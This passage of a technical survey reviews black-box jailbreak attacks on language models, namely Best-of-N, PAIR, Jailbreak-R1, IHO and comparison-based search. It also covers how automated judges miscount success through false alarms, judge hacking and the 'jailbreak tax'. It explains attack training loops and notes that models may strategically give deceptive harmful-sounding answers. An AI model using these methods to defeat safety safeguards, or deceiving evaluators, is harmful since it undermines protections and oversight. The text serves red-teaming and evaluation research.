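| Graded, 1 to 10 | 86% | 0.28 |
| Graded, 1 to 10, with revision (AMIS) | 88% | 0.42 |

Revising the instructions raised the success rate by two percentage points, or one request out of 50. The StrongREJECT score rose more, from 0.28 to 0.42, so revision seems to have produced more useful answers rather than more successes. But this happened only when AMIS also carried the best prompts over each time the instructions changed. Without that carryover, its success rate was 80% and its StrongREJECT score was 0.28.

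The first three rows are harder to reconcile with the case for dense scores. Koo and colleagues write that the graded scale did best on both measures, but the yes-or-no verdict has the higher StrongREJECT score in their results. StrongREJECT was one of the best methods in the comparisons with human raters, yet it did worst as a guide for the search, even when StrongREJECT itself scored the resulting attacks. It gives every refusal a zero, but that can't be the whole reason, because the yes-or-no verdict also gives every refusal the same score. A scoring method that grades finished attacks well may therefore be a poor guide for finding them, though one run on 50 requests can't establish this.

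A scale finer than 1 to 10 did not help either. AMIS succeeded on 82% of requests with a scale from 1 to 5, 88% with 1 to 10 and 72% with 1 to 100. Koo and colleagues attributed the last result to extra noise.

The main objection to the headline results is that they are circular. AMIS revises its scoring to match yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, and the same model with the same instructions also determines whether the attack has succeeded.

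Koo and colleagues checked for circularity by grading the attacks again with HarmBench's instructions, which the search had not used. The AMIS success rate fell from 88% to 72% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 100% to 94% on Claude Sonnet 4. The best rival attack reached 42% on both models. On the 100 JailbreakBench requests, the AMIS rates for these two models didn't change. Circularity may explain part of the original success rates, but not the lead over other attacks.

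The recheck changed the instructions but kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so it would not reveal errors that the model makes under both sets of instructions. Koo and colleagues did find that some completely safe responses received graded scores as high as 9 because they were detailed, set out in steps or used words associated with danger. Revision made the score better at recognising harmful responses but hardly changed how it treated harmless ones. They consider this an acceptable trade-off for safety, since the judge misses fewer harmful responses. In a search, however, prompts that draw these high-scoring safe responses can stay among the five best and shape the next round.

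## How the score steers the search when only text comes back

With black-box access, each score describes only the prompt just tried. A search can still improve by trying variations and keeping the better ones. How quickly it improves depends on where new prompts come from and how the attack uses failed tries. Best-of-N ignores failures, while PAIR shows them to a language model that writes the next prompt. Comparison attacks choose between two versions of a prompt, and trained attackers use thousands of scored tries to update the model that writes the prompts.

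### Repeated sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) describes the simplest of these attacks. A program makes small random changes to the characters of a harmful request, sends it, and has GPT-4o grade the response. After a failure, it makes new random changes to the original request. It stops at the first success or after N tries. The grade affects when the program stops but not what it tries next, so a dense score would not help.

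With 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending Sonnet the plain request a single time succeeded on 0.6%. With 100 tries, the attack already succeeded on 50% against GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41% against Sonnet. Over thousands of tries, even a good judge will wrongly flag some responses, so Hughes and colleagues read every flagged response. They counted incomplete answers as successes if the answers contained relevant information.

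With 500 tries, Best-of-N's random changes made it succeed 3.5 to 22 times as often as resending the plain request, depending on the model. But a prompt that works once may not work reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again, only about 20% of the responses were harmful.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that N is meaningful only if the tries differ. If the prompt is fixed and the model always returns its most likely response, 1,000 tries amount to one. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses divided by N.

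If a tester has stored M different tries at a request and k of them succeeded, the chance that N tries drawn from the store include a success is

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}.$$

If 5 of 512 tries succeed, for example, 100 of those tries have a 66% chance of including at least one success. On average, the first success comes at try (M + 1)/(k + 1), where M is the number of tries and k is the number of successes. Here that is about the 86th try.

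### Does success follow a power law?

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rose with N in a regular way, which they described by a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}.$$

The constants a and b differ between models. With b at 0.3, ten times as many tries halve the left-hand side, which would raise a 50% success rate to 71%. A tester could use such a law to estimate how often an attacker with more tries might succeed. Fitted to the first 1,000 tries with text prompts, the law predicted the rate at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. It consistently underestimated the rate for the most vulnerable models.

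Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the law. If each try at request b succeeds with chance p_b, the request survives N tries with probability (1 − p_b)^N, which falls exponentially. The failure rate on a benchmark of B requests is the average of these curves:

$$1 - \text{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (1 - p_b)^N.$$

Easy requests drop out first and leave the hard ones, so the average falls more slowly than the curve for a typical request. The shape of the average curve depends on how the chances p_b are distributed across requests, and only certain distributions give a power law.

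Biroli derives the spread from a model that physicists use for glasses, in which particles sit in traps and escape by chance. The probability that variation a of request b draws a harmful response is

$$p_{b,a} = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T}\right).$$

Here α_b is a barrier that belongs to the request, η_{b,a} is a second barrier that changes at random with each variation, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Suppose α is 2 and T is 1. A variation with η = 3 succeeds 0.7% of the time, and one with η = 0.5 succeeds 8%. Best-of-N keeps drawing variations until one has a low second barrier and gets a lucky response. This suggests why a successful prompt often fails when someone resends it, since even a good variation leaves the first barrier in place.

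Five numbers describe a target model: the average and spread of each kind of barrier, and the correlation between them. The model predicts that the exponent grows with N instead of staying constant. In Biroli's experiments it rose from 0.1 at 2 tries to above 2 at somewhere between 100 and 1,000. (These exponents describe the failure rate rather than −log(ASR), but the two quantities are nearly equal when most attacks succeed.)

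The trap model also extrapolated better than a power law. Both were fitted to the same data from two Qwen models, with at most 100 variations per request. The trap model predicted the failure rate at up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2, while the power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge.

Other researchers had reported that the power law gives way to an exponential at large N. Biroli attributes this to the size of the benchmark. With 400 requests, only the hardest one still matters once N is large enough, and the curve for a single request is exponential. Smaller subsets of the requests reached this point at smaller N, as the explanation predicts.

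All of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added noise to the target model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires white-box access, although a check with character changes showed the same structure. The main judge was also poor. On one model, a human reader agreed with only 14% of its harmful flags. The extrapolation still worked with HarmBench's classifier, and the reader agreed with 79% of that classifier's flags.

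Biroli's results therefore don't overturn the forecasts for closed models, which were fairly accurate over a tenfold increase in tries. But a rising exponent would explain why those forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. A tester who extrapolates a power law from a small number of tries is likely to underestimate what an attack can do with many more.

### Feeding the failure back as text

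PAIR's score is 0 after every failure, so the attacker model can't use it to work out which failed prompt came closest. The useful information is in the response, which shows, for instance, whether the target model refused outright or answered a harmless version of the request.

Chao and colleagues tested which parts of the attacker's instructions mattered, with Vicuna as the target. The full instructions succeeded on 93% of requests. Without the instruction to assess what each new prompt improved, the rate was 87%, and without the worked examples it was 76%. The examples supplied at the start therefore made more difference than the attacker's written analysis of failures.

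The gains from refinement also shrank quickly. When conversations could run for up to 12 rounds, successes were most likely at the first or second query. In conversations longer than 50 rounds, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. This is why PAIR runs 30 conversations of three rounds instead of a few long ones. The first query in each conversation is written before any feedback arrives, so on Vicuna much of PAIR's strength comes from a language model making 30 sensible first attempts. Vicuna is weakly defended, though, and refinement may matter more on models where first attempts rarely work.

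### Asking the target model to compare

The attack in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gets its signal from the target model itself. It changes part of the prompt at random, asks the model whether the old or new version is closer to the attack's goal, and continues from the version the model picks.

Asking the model to compare two versions works better than asking it to rate one. In a test with images, an open model asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 100 answered almost only with 0, 5 or 95, which hid small improvements. Its choices between two images agreed with its internal probabilities well enough to guide a search. Wrongly rejecting a better version only slows the search down, because the attack can try another change.

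With at most 200 queries per request, the attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of 50 AdvBench requests on five models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude Sonnet 4, it succeeded on 40%. The attack started from suffixes that earlier researchers had tailored to each model. On GPT-4 Turbo, these suffixes already worked for 54% of the requests.

The attack needs only text from the target model, but it still uses a reference answer, since the goal in the jailbreak experiments was an affirmative opening. The question to the target model could instead describe a harmful answer in general terms, but a safety-trained model might then refuse to compare. GPT-4o mini refused even with the existing question.

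### Training an attacker across requests

The attacks described so far start from nothing with each new request. A trained attacker carries over what it learned from earlier ones.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write jailbreaks in three stages. The model first imitated 2,000 examples, then earned rewards for prompts that kept to the harmful request and differed from one another. In the last stage, a prompt earned a reward only if a judge counted the target model's response as a success, with a bonus for diversity. The reinforcement learning method counts a prompt as good if it scores above the average of the group written for the same request.

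If every prompt in a group fails, they all score 0 and the attacker learns nothing. Guo and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning the target model on harmful answers to make three weakened copies, then training the attacker on the weakest copy first and the strongest last. When they trained the attacker directly on the original model, the reward did not rise steadily. Making the copies requires the target's weights, so the training is not black-box, even though the finished attacker needs only text.

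With up to five tries per request, the trained attacker succeeded on 62% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 36% against Claude 3.5, compared with 35% and 18.5% for PAIR. The 7,000 requests collected for the project include 397 from HarmBench, so the attacker may have been trained on some of the test requests. Further training against one particular model helped little. It raised the success rate by 3.8 points on Llama-2-7B and lowered it by 4.3 points on Llama-3-8B.

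### IHO step by step

IHO, the attack from *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, also trains an attacker but needs only the target model's text output. The attacker is LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. It starts from a row of blanks and fills them in any order, so later text can influence earlier text.

Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, had already used this ability for an attack called Inpainting, in which they fixed a compliant response and had the model fill in a prompt that might have come before it. IHO starts from this attack, so a reference answer helps produce its first prompts, although none enters its score.

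Each training cycle has three steps:

1. The attacker writes 15,360 prompts for 60 harmful requests, or about 256 per request. The target model responds to each, and StrongREJECT scores the responses from 0 to 1.
2. For each request, the program takes the eight or so highest-scoring prompts, drops any that scored below 0.35, and pairs the rest with the lowest-scoring prompts, best with worst.
3. The attacker trains on these pairs until the average score of newly written prompts stops rising.

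The improved attacker then writes a new set of prompts, and the process repeats for six cycles. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^+)}{\pi_0(p^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^-)}{\pi_0(p^-)}\right)\right].$$

Here p⁺ is the preferred prompt of a pair and p⁻ the rejected one. π_θ is the probability of a prompt under the attacker being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the frozen original. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps the attacker close to the original. Before training, the two probabilities are equal, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes p⁺ ten times as likely and p⁻ a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

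The loss contains only the attacker's own probabilities. The target model's response affects the loss only through the ranking, so the target can be a whole system with filters around it. DPO can also reuse the same pairs many times without new queries, while the kind of reinforcement learning used for Jailbreak-R1 needs new responses at every step.

The attacker learns from a failed prompt only if another prompt for the same request scored higher. If no prompt reaches 0.35, the request contributes no pairs in that cycle. A graded judge makes this less common, since a partial answer can clear the threshold and give the attacker something to build on. The untrained attacker often writes empty or garbled prompts, which end up among the rejected ones, so the first cycle partly teaches it to write coherently.

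### What IHO achieved

The researchers divided JailbreakBench's 100 requests into 60 for training and 40 held out for testing, balanced across ten categories. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 512 responses scored above 0.8 on StrongREJECT. The table shows success rates on the held-out requests. The detector is a separate model that checks prompts and responses and replaces harmful output with a refusal. Latent and continuous adversarial training both make a model more resistant to disturbances in its internal processing.

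| Target model | PAIR | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Inpainting | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65% | 57% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 60% | 88% | 68% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 72% | 68% | 50% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | 23% | 12% | 55% | 30% | 65% |
| Circuit breakers | 12% | 12% | 17% | 25% | 72% |
| Circuit breakers with detector | 0% | 7% | 10% | 20% | 57% |
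| Latent adversarial training | 12% | 0% | 38% | 23% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 17% | 0% | 45% | 23% | 53% |

IHO comes first in every row, but each request is worth 2.5 points, so its lead on each of the last two models is three requests. On the 60 training requests, Jailbreak-R1 beat IHO on Qwen2.5-7B (92% to 87%), and Best-of-N tied with it on Llama 3. IHO's advantage is clearest against circuit breakers. The researchers also tested GCG and AmpleGCG, a model trained to write GCG-like suffixes. GCG reached about 80% on the Qwen models but no more than 10% on the defended models it could attack, and AmpleGCG never exceeded 25%.

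The threshold of 0.8 puts Best-of-N at a disadvantage. At 0.5, Best-of-N succeeded on every held-out request with the three undefended models, the same as IHO. On these models, repeated sampling often found a somewhat harmful answer but less often a seriously harmful one. On circuit breakers, IHO did better at both thresholds, and its success rate at 0.5 was 100%, compared with 55% for Best-of-N.

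Each attack in the table got 512 responses per request, but that count excludes training. IHO had already sent each target model at least 92,160 prompts during training, or 1,536 per training request. Jailbreak-R1 ran as published, with no training against these targets. PAIR used its 512 responses on separate one-round conversations, so it never refined a prompt after a failure and became another form of repeated sampling. The table is therefore good evidence that training against a particular target helps, but weak evidence on whether IHO's training method is better than Jailbreak-R1's or how much refinement would have helped PAIR.

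Inpainting is the most informative comparison because IHO starts from the same model and differs mainly in its training, though it also writes shorter prompts. IHO outperforms Inpainting by 22 to 47 points when graded by StrongREJECT, but StrongREJECT also guided IHO's training. Under HarmBench's classifier, which was not used in training, the gain is 0 to 25 points. On circuit breakers, it falls from 47 points to 10. Success rates were also lower when humans checked the responses.

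The method works with other attackers too. When the researchers used it to train a Llama 3 8B model that writes prompts the way PAIR does, the success rate rose on every target except circuit breakers. On that target, the success rate fell even though the average score on the training requests rose from 0.07 to 0.31. The researchers suspect that the attacker had learned to ask for milder things, which more often drew slightly harmful responses but rarely ones that scored above 0.8.

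IHO's attackers can also transfer to models they have never queried, including a commercial service in one test. Transfer worked best between models of similar robustness. An attacker trained on a weakly defended model usually failed against a strong one, and attackers trained on strong models did less well against weak models than attackers trained on weak ones.

### Queries, training and reuse

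| Attack | What a failed try changes | Most queries per request in the main tests | Training | Use on a new target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Nothing | 10,000 | None | Start again |
| PAIR | The next prompt | 90 | None | Start again or resend old successes |
| Asking for Directions | Which version to keep | 200 | None | Start again |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Nothing once trained | 5 | About 6,000 requests, with weakened copies of a target | Use unchanged |
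| IHO | Nothing once trained | 512 | At least 92,160 queries to the target | Use unchanged if similarly robust, otherwise retrain |

Jailbreak prompts that succeed on one model also work on some others. Of the PAIR prompts that had succeeded on GPT-4, 65% also worked on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro, but only 2% worked on Llama-2.

Whether training is worthwhile depends on how many requests the tester has. The IHO paper reports how many tries per request each attack needed to succeed on 30% of requests. IHO needed 11, Jailbreak-R1 71, Inpainting 252 and one-round PAIR 416. At those rates, IHO would make up for its 92,160 training queries after about 230 requests compared with PAIR, and after about 1,500 compared with Jailbreak-R1, which someone else has already trained.

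They also estimate that IHO needs far less computation, but they appear to count 75 passes through the attacker model per prompt for PAIR and Jailbreak-R1, when that number applies to Inpainting. With one pass per prompt, Jailbreak-R1 would need slightly less computation than IHO to reach the same 30%.

For a single request, or a weakly defended model, sampling from an untrained attacker may be enough. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, had the small model GPT-2 write suffixes and kept the best of N. They compared this with AdvPrompter, which trains its suffix writer. Averaged over six target models, AdvPrompter succeeded on 46% of requests with one try and 87% with 100, while the untrained attacker reached 33% and 79%. Setup took 22 hours for AdvPrompter and 37 seconds for the untrained attacker.

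They also proved a limit on how far the best of N samples can fall short of the best possible attacker:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\text{KL}(\rho^*, \rho_0)}{N - 1}.$$

The numerator measures how much the prompts of the best attacker, ρ*, differ from those of the untrained one, ρ₀. Raising N from 11 tries to 101 makes the limit ten times smaller. But if the untrained attacker would almost never write the prompts that work, the numerator is large and the limit is too large to be useful at any practical N. This may be why training helped so much against circuit breakers, where 512 tries by the untrained attacker reached only 25%.

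## How the score goes wrong

A reference-free attack inherits its judge's errors. Two judges can score the same attack differently. A judge can also count harmless responses as successes, and the search can end up optimizing for them. Even a response that complies with the request may be wrong or useless.

### One attack, two success rates

Lin and colleagues graded PathSeeker and its rivals with both GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PathSeeker's best template succeeded on 82% of questions according to GPT-4o-mini and 45% according to Llama Guard. With five templates instead of one, the rates were 95% and 78%. The table shows both judges' ratings for this and some other pairings of attack and model. The CodeChameleon figures are for its text mode, not its code mode, and the other figures are for the best single version of each attack.

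| Target model | Attack | GPT-4o-mini | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PathSeeker | 82% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CodeChameleon | 32% | 31% |
| Llama-2-13b | PathSeeker | 94% | 62% |
| Llama-2-13b | Cipher | 89% | 81% |
| GLM-4-air | CodeChameleon | 73% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Jailbroken | 45% | 60% |

Changing the judge can change which attack looks best. PathSeeker beats Cipher on Llama-2-13b under GPT-4o-mini but loses to it under Llama Guard. On Claude, the same switch cuts PathSeeker's lead over CodeChameleon from 50 points to 14. No fixed correction would reconcile the two judges' scores, because Llama Guard gives the higher rate in the last row.

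The disagreement is partly about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Lin and colleagues' criteria for GPT-4o-mini include responses that are only partly inappropriate or that encourage misconduct indirectly. Llama Guard may also miss real successes, as an earlier version often did in the PAIR experiments. The true success rate on Claude could therefore be close to either figure.

GPT-4o-mini was also the judge during PathSeeker's search, so PathSeeker may have found responses that this model overrates. That can't explain the whole pattern, because CodeChameleon, which uses a fixed format and doesn't search, has the largest drop in the table.

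Lin and colleagues checked 50 verdicts and found no errors, which suggests an overall error rate below about 6%. But they drew the 50 at random from all their experiments, so few can have involved PathSeeker's attack on Claude. The check therefore doesn't establish how accurate the verdicts on that attack were.

### Worked example: a judge that is 95% accurate

Suppose an attack draws 1,000 responses from a well-defended model, and 2% of them are harmful. The judge detects 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

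| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 949 of the 1,000 responses. Yet of the 67 that it flags as successes, 49 are harmless, so about 73% of the flagged successes are false:

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.05}{0.98 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.90} \approx 0.73.$$

The share of flagged successes that are false depends heavily on how often the attack actually works. If half the responses were harmful, the same judge would flag 450 harmful ones and 25 harmless ones, so only 5% of the flagged successes would be false. Overcounting is therefore worst for models that rarely produce harmful responses, and it makes them look less safe than they are.

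### What human readers found

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* includes a human check of StrongREJECT's scores. One of the researchers read responses that had scored above 0.8 and marked each as harmful or not, without knowing which attack or model had produced it. The researcher labelled 100 responses for each pairing of attack and target model, or all of them if there were fewer.

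The largest gap in the study came when Inpainting, the untrained attack that IHO starts from, was used against circuit breakers. StrongREJECT counted the attack as successful on 36.7% of requests, 3.1 times the human reader's 11.7%. The gap depends on one person's reading of 65 responses, but these were all the flagged responses, so no error came from sampling them.

Inpainting doesn't use StrongREJECT in its search, so it can't have learned to exploit that judge. The situation resembles the worked example because the attack made 128 tries per request, the judge flagged only around 1% of the responses, and most of those flags were false.

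Where they had labelled only a sample, the researchers used it to correct the success rate. If a share p̂ of the labelled responses is really harmful, and request z has K_z flagged responses, the corrected rate over B requests is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{z=1}^{B}\left[1 - (1 - \hat{p})^{K_z}\right].$$

If p̂ is 0.5, a request with one flagged response counts as 0.5 of a success, and a request with three flagged responses counts as 0.875. The correction lowered the success rates, most of all on circuit breakers, but IHO remained well ahead of Inpainting.

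The formula assumes that false alarms are independent and equally common for every request. If a request keeps producing the same harmless but convincing response, three flags are no stronger evidence than one, and the corrected rate is still too high. The formula also leaves out harmful responses that scored below 0.8.

### Judges against 6,642 human labels

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They attacked four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 100 requests from HarmBench, using repeated plain requests, GCG, REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N. StrongREJECT scored the responses, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5.

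The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses. Paid annotators who had passed a ten-question test labelled 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the annotators' labels and agreed with them on whether the response was harmful in 95% of cases.

They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time overall. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain requests, and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

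Changing the threshold for success would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one, depending on the attack. This measure does not depend on the threshold.

These results differ from Mu's, where HarmBench's classifier agreed with people on 88% of responses, probably because of how the responses were selected. Schwinn and colleagues tested only responses that StrongREJECT had already classified as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. StrongREJECT had misclassified the harmless responses that remained, and another judge was more likely to misclassify them than most harmless responses.

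The study therefore shows that judges are close to guessing on responses that another judge has already flagged, but not that they guess on everything they read. This is still a problem for automated testing, because a success rate is a count of flagged responses. It also gives reason to doubt that a second judge can correct the first one's mistakes.

The study gives no usable estimate of StrongREJECT's precision, the share of its flagged responses that are harmful. The paper describes 1,437 responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 as 22%, so either the percentages or the counts must be swapped.

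Schwinn and colleagues also corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the precision for that attack. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. This correction is harsh on an attack that draws several flagged responses to the same request, because the attack succeeds if even one of them is harmful. This may partly explain the size of the reversal.

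They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged responses are harmful and the errors are independent, the chance of getting at least one harmful response rises from 30% with one flagged response to 83% with five.

### Worked example: 100 tries at one request

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer to a certain request, and the judge raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless responses. If an attack makes 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one false success is

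$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

On a benchmark of such requests, the attack's measured success rate against a perfectly safe model would be about 63%. With 512 tries, the number used in the main IHO tests, the rate would be 99%. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% with 512 tries, the judge would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless response in 10,000.

In practice, false alarms probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower these figures. They would still inflate the score, and they distort comparisons between attacks because an attack that makes more tries has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

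### Judge hacking

Judge hacking means finding prompts whose responses score high with the judge without being harmful, whether or not anyone intends to cheat. Schwinn and colleagues distinguish explicit judge hacking, where the judge's score steers the search (a risk for REINFORCE), from implicit judge hacking, where an attack samples so many responses that some fool the judge (a risk for Best-of-N). They class PAIR as free of both, but its judge determines when the search stops, so a false positive can end a PAIR search too.

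The IHO researchers found a clear example of the danger while choosing a judge. Circuit breakers often make a model return empty or incoherent text. The judge Aegis counted empty responses as successes, and Llama Guard 3 and 4 gave high scores to toxic gibberish. An attacker trained with one of those judges would earn rewards for triggering the defence.

The IHO paper uses StrongREJECT partly because its ratings for specific and convincing content should give gibberish a low score. Incoherent responses became rarer during IHO's training and had largely disappeared by the sixth cycle. This is evidence against the crudest kind of judge hacking, but fluent responses can also be false successes.

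The usual remedy is to grade the finished attack with a judge that took no part in the search. Suppose this second judge has the same error rates as the one in the first worked example, its errors are independent, and a response counts only if both judges mark it harmful. About 16 of the 18 harmful responses would still count, along with two or three of the 49 harmless ones. The share of counted responses that are actually harmless would fall from 73% to 13%.

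Real judges don't make their errors independently. Schwinn and colleagues measured each of their four judges' accuracy on responses that the other three got wrong. For the three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, accuracy on these responses fell to between 17% and 30%. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Their average scores also had no clear relationship with the human ratings.

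The remedy is even weaker if the second judge is the same model with new instructions, as in the recheck of AMIS. It also fails if researchers try several versions of an attack and publish the one that scores best with the second judge, because that judge is then part of the search.

A second judge can also inflate the score if it grades every try. In the IHO tests, a request counted as a success if HarmBench's classifier, the second judge, flagged any of its 512 responses. By that measure, Inpainting succeeded on 50% of the held-out requests against circuit breakers, compared with 25% when StrongREJECT was the judge. Some of the additional successes may be false positives, since the classifier had 512 chances per request to make one. A stricter test would use the first judge to pick one response per request and the second to grade only that response.

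As another safeguard, Biroli repeated every analysis for two Qwen models with labels that required both judges to agree on each response. This removes errors that only one judge makes. To catch errors that both make, someone has to read a sample of the flagged responses.

### Decoys that look like success

A defender can exploit the judge. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* describes ProAct, a defence that replaces refusals with harmless text made to look like a successful jailbreak. If the attack's judge scores that text as a success, the attack stops searching before it finds a prompt that works.

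ProAct first checks whether the target model has refused. If it has, a second model writes a decoy from a short summary of the topic, without seeing the original prompt. A third model judges whether the decoy looks like real harmful help and explains any weakness. The second model then revises the decoy until it passes or the attempts run out. In a test on HarmBench requests, 86% to 99% of the decoys eventually passed, depending on which of three models judged them (GPT-5 accepted 89%).

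The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench requests with GPT-4.1 mini as the target. X-Teaming is an attack that spans several conversation turns.

| Attack | Without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 0% |
| TAP | 82% | 0% |
| X-Teaming | 98% | 55% |

These rates come from the attacks' own reports, which makes them hard to interpret. If a decoy fools an attack's judge, the attack should report a success, which should raise its rate. The rates fell instead, which makes sense only if something else later identified the decoys as failures or if ProAct stopped the attacks in some other way. The bypass test is therefore better evidence than the success rates that decoys can fool a judge.

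The experiments also favoured the defence, because GPT-4.1 mini was both the judge inside the attacks and, by default, the model that checked ProAct's decoys. ProAct could therefore refine its decoys against the same model it had to fool. An attacker who uses a different judge, or who reads the final response, might not be fooled.

Decoys can cause errors in both directions for someone testing a system with such a defence. If the tester counts them as successes, the system looks more vulnerable than it is. If the tester discards them after the search has stopped, the system may look safer than it is, because a longer search might have found a real jailbreak. A trained attack such as IHO would also learn to prefer prompts that draw decoys.

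Models may produce similar text without any added defence. Schwinn and colleagues cite Panfilov and colleagues (2025) on "strategic dishonesty", in which a model writes answers that sound harmful but are deceptive, and safety classifiers accept them as genuine.

### The jailbreak tax

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a wrong answer. Most judges don't check whether the answer is correct, and the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* measure compliance rather than correctness. Under those labels, malicious code that doesn't run still counts as harmful if the model attempted the task.

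Few annotators or judges have the expertise to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore measured correctness using harmless questions with known answers, which they made models refuse. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, and harder competition problems from MATH.

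The researchers made models refuse by using a system prompt that forbade the topic or by fine-tuning them on examples of refusals. They couldn't fine-tune Claude 3.5 Haiku in this way, so they reworded maths problems to involve crimes or weapons, which the model's existing safety training made it refuse. They also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions to check that strange wording alone didn't cause the errors.

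They then ran eight jailbreak methods and compared the accuracy of the answers with the original model's accuracy. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

The second accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't raise an attack's tax. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of the GSM8K problems. With a system prompt forbidding maths, PAIR's tax was up to 91%, so only about 8% of the answers it obtained were right. The highest tax across all the tests was 92%.

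Other methods reduced accuracy very little. Adding a system prompt instruction that cancelled the ban left accuracy unchanged. Fine-tuning the models to stop refusing mostly preserved it, as did many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions. The models could therefore still solve the problems, and the loss came from the way certain attacks presented them.

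Some of the accuracy lost under PAIR may come from changes to the problem itself. If the attacker model drops a number or changes the wording, the target model can solve the altered problem correctly and still be marked wrong. Nikolić and colleagues tried to limit this with a version of PAIR told to change only the context around the question. The cause hardly matters to a real attacker, because the answer is useless whether the problem was changed or the target model made a mistake.

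An attack's success rate was a poor guide to its tax. GCG and TAP got answers to a similar share of the GSM8K problems, but differed greatly in how many of those answers were right. On the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, the attacks that most often got an answer to the biosecurity questions tended to have the highest tax. The tax wasn't generally lower for larger models or consistently higher for harder maths problems.

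The loss of accuracy was smaller on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only closed model in the study. PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, and its accuracy fell by up to 26%. These figures may not carry over well to real harmful requests, because a single mistake makes a maths answer wrong, while a harmful plan with one mistake may still be useful.

### Declining the request and helping anyway

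Some responses are hard to score even for a careful reader. Developers now train some models to offer whatever help seems safe instead of simply refusing. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (Wang, Sycara and Xie, 2026) uses the term "para-jailbreaking" for cases where such a model declines the request but adds related content that is itself harmful.

They split the response into the direct answer, y_direct, which may be a refusal, and the alternative content, y_alt. Their judge counts the response as harmful if either part is:

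$$J(y) = \max\{J(y_{\text{direct}}),\, J(y_{\text{alt}})\}.$$

Other scoring rules can give the same response a different result. StrongREJECT's formula gives 0 to any response marked as a refusal, whatever follows the refusal. On Schwinn and colleagues' scale, the response could count as an indirect refusal, which is harmless, or as partial compliance, which is harmful.

There is a good case for counting such responses, since an attacker can use the information regardless of the sentence before it. But "related" has no clear boundary, and much related content is public knowledge. Nikolić and colleagues similarly argue that, for jailbreaks in general, it is often unclear whether an internet search would have served the attacker just as well. Judging two parts also gives the judge two chances to be wrong. If each part has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the whole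 response has a nearly 10% chance of one.

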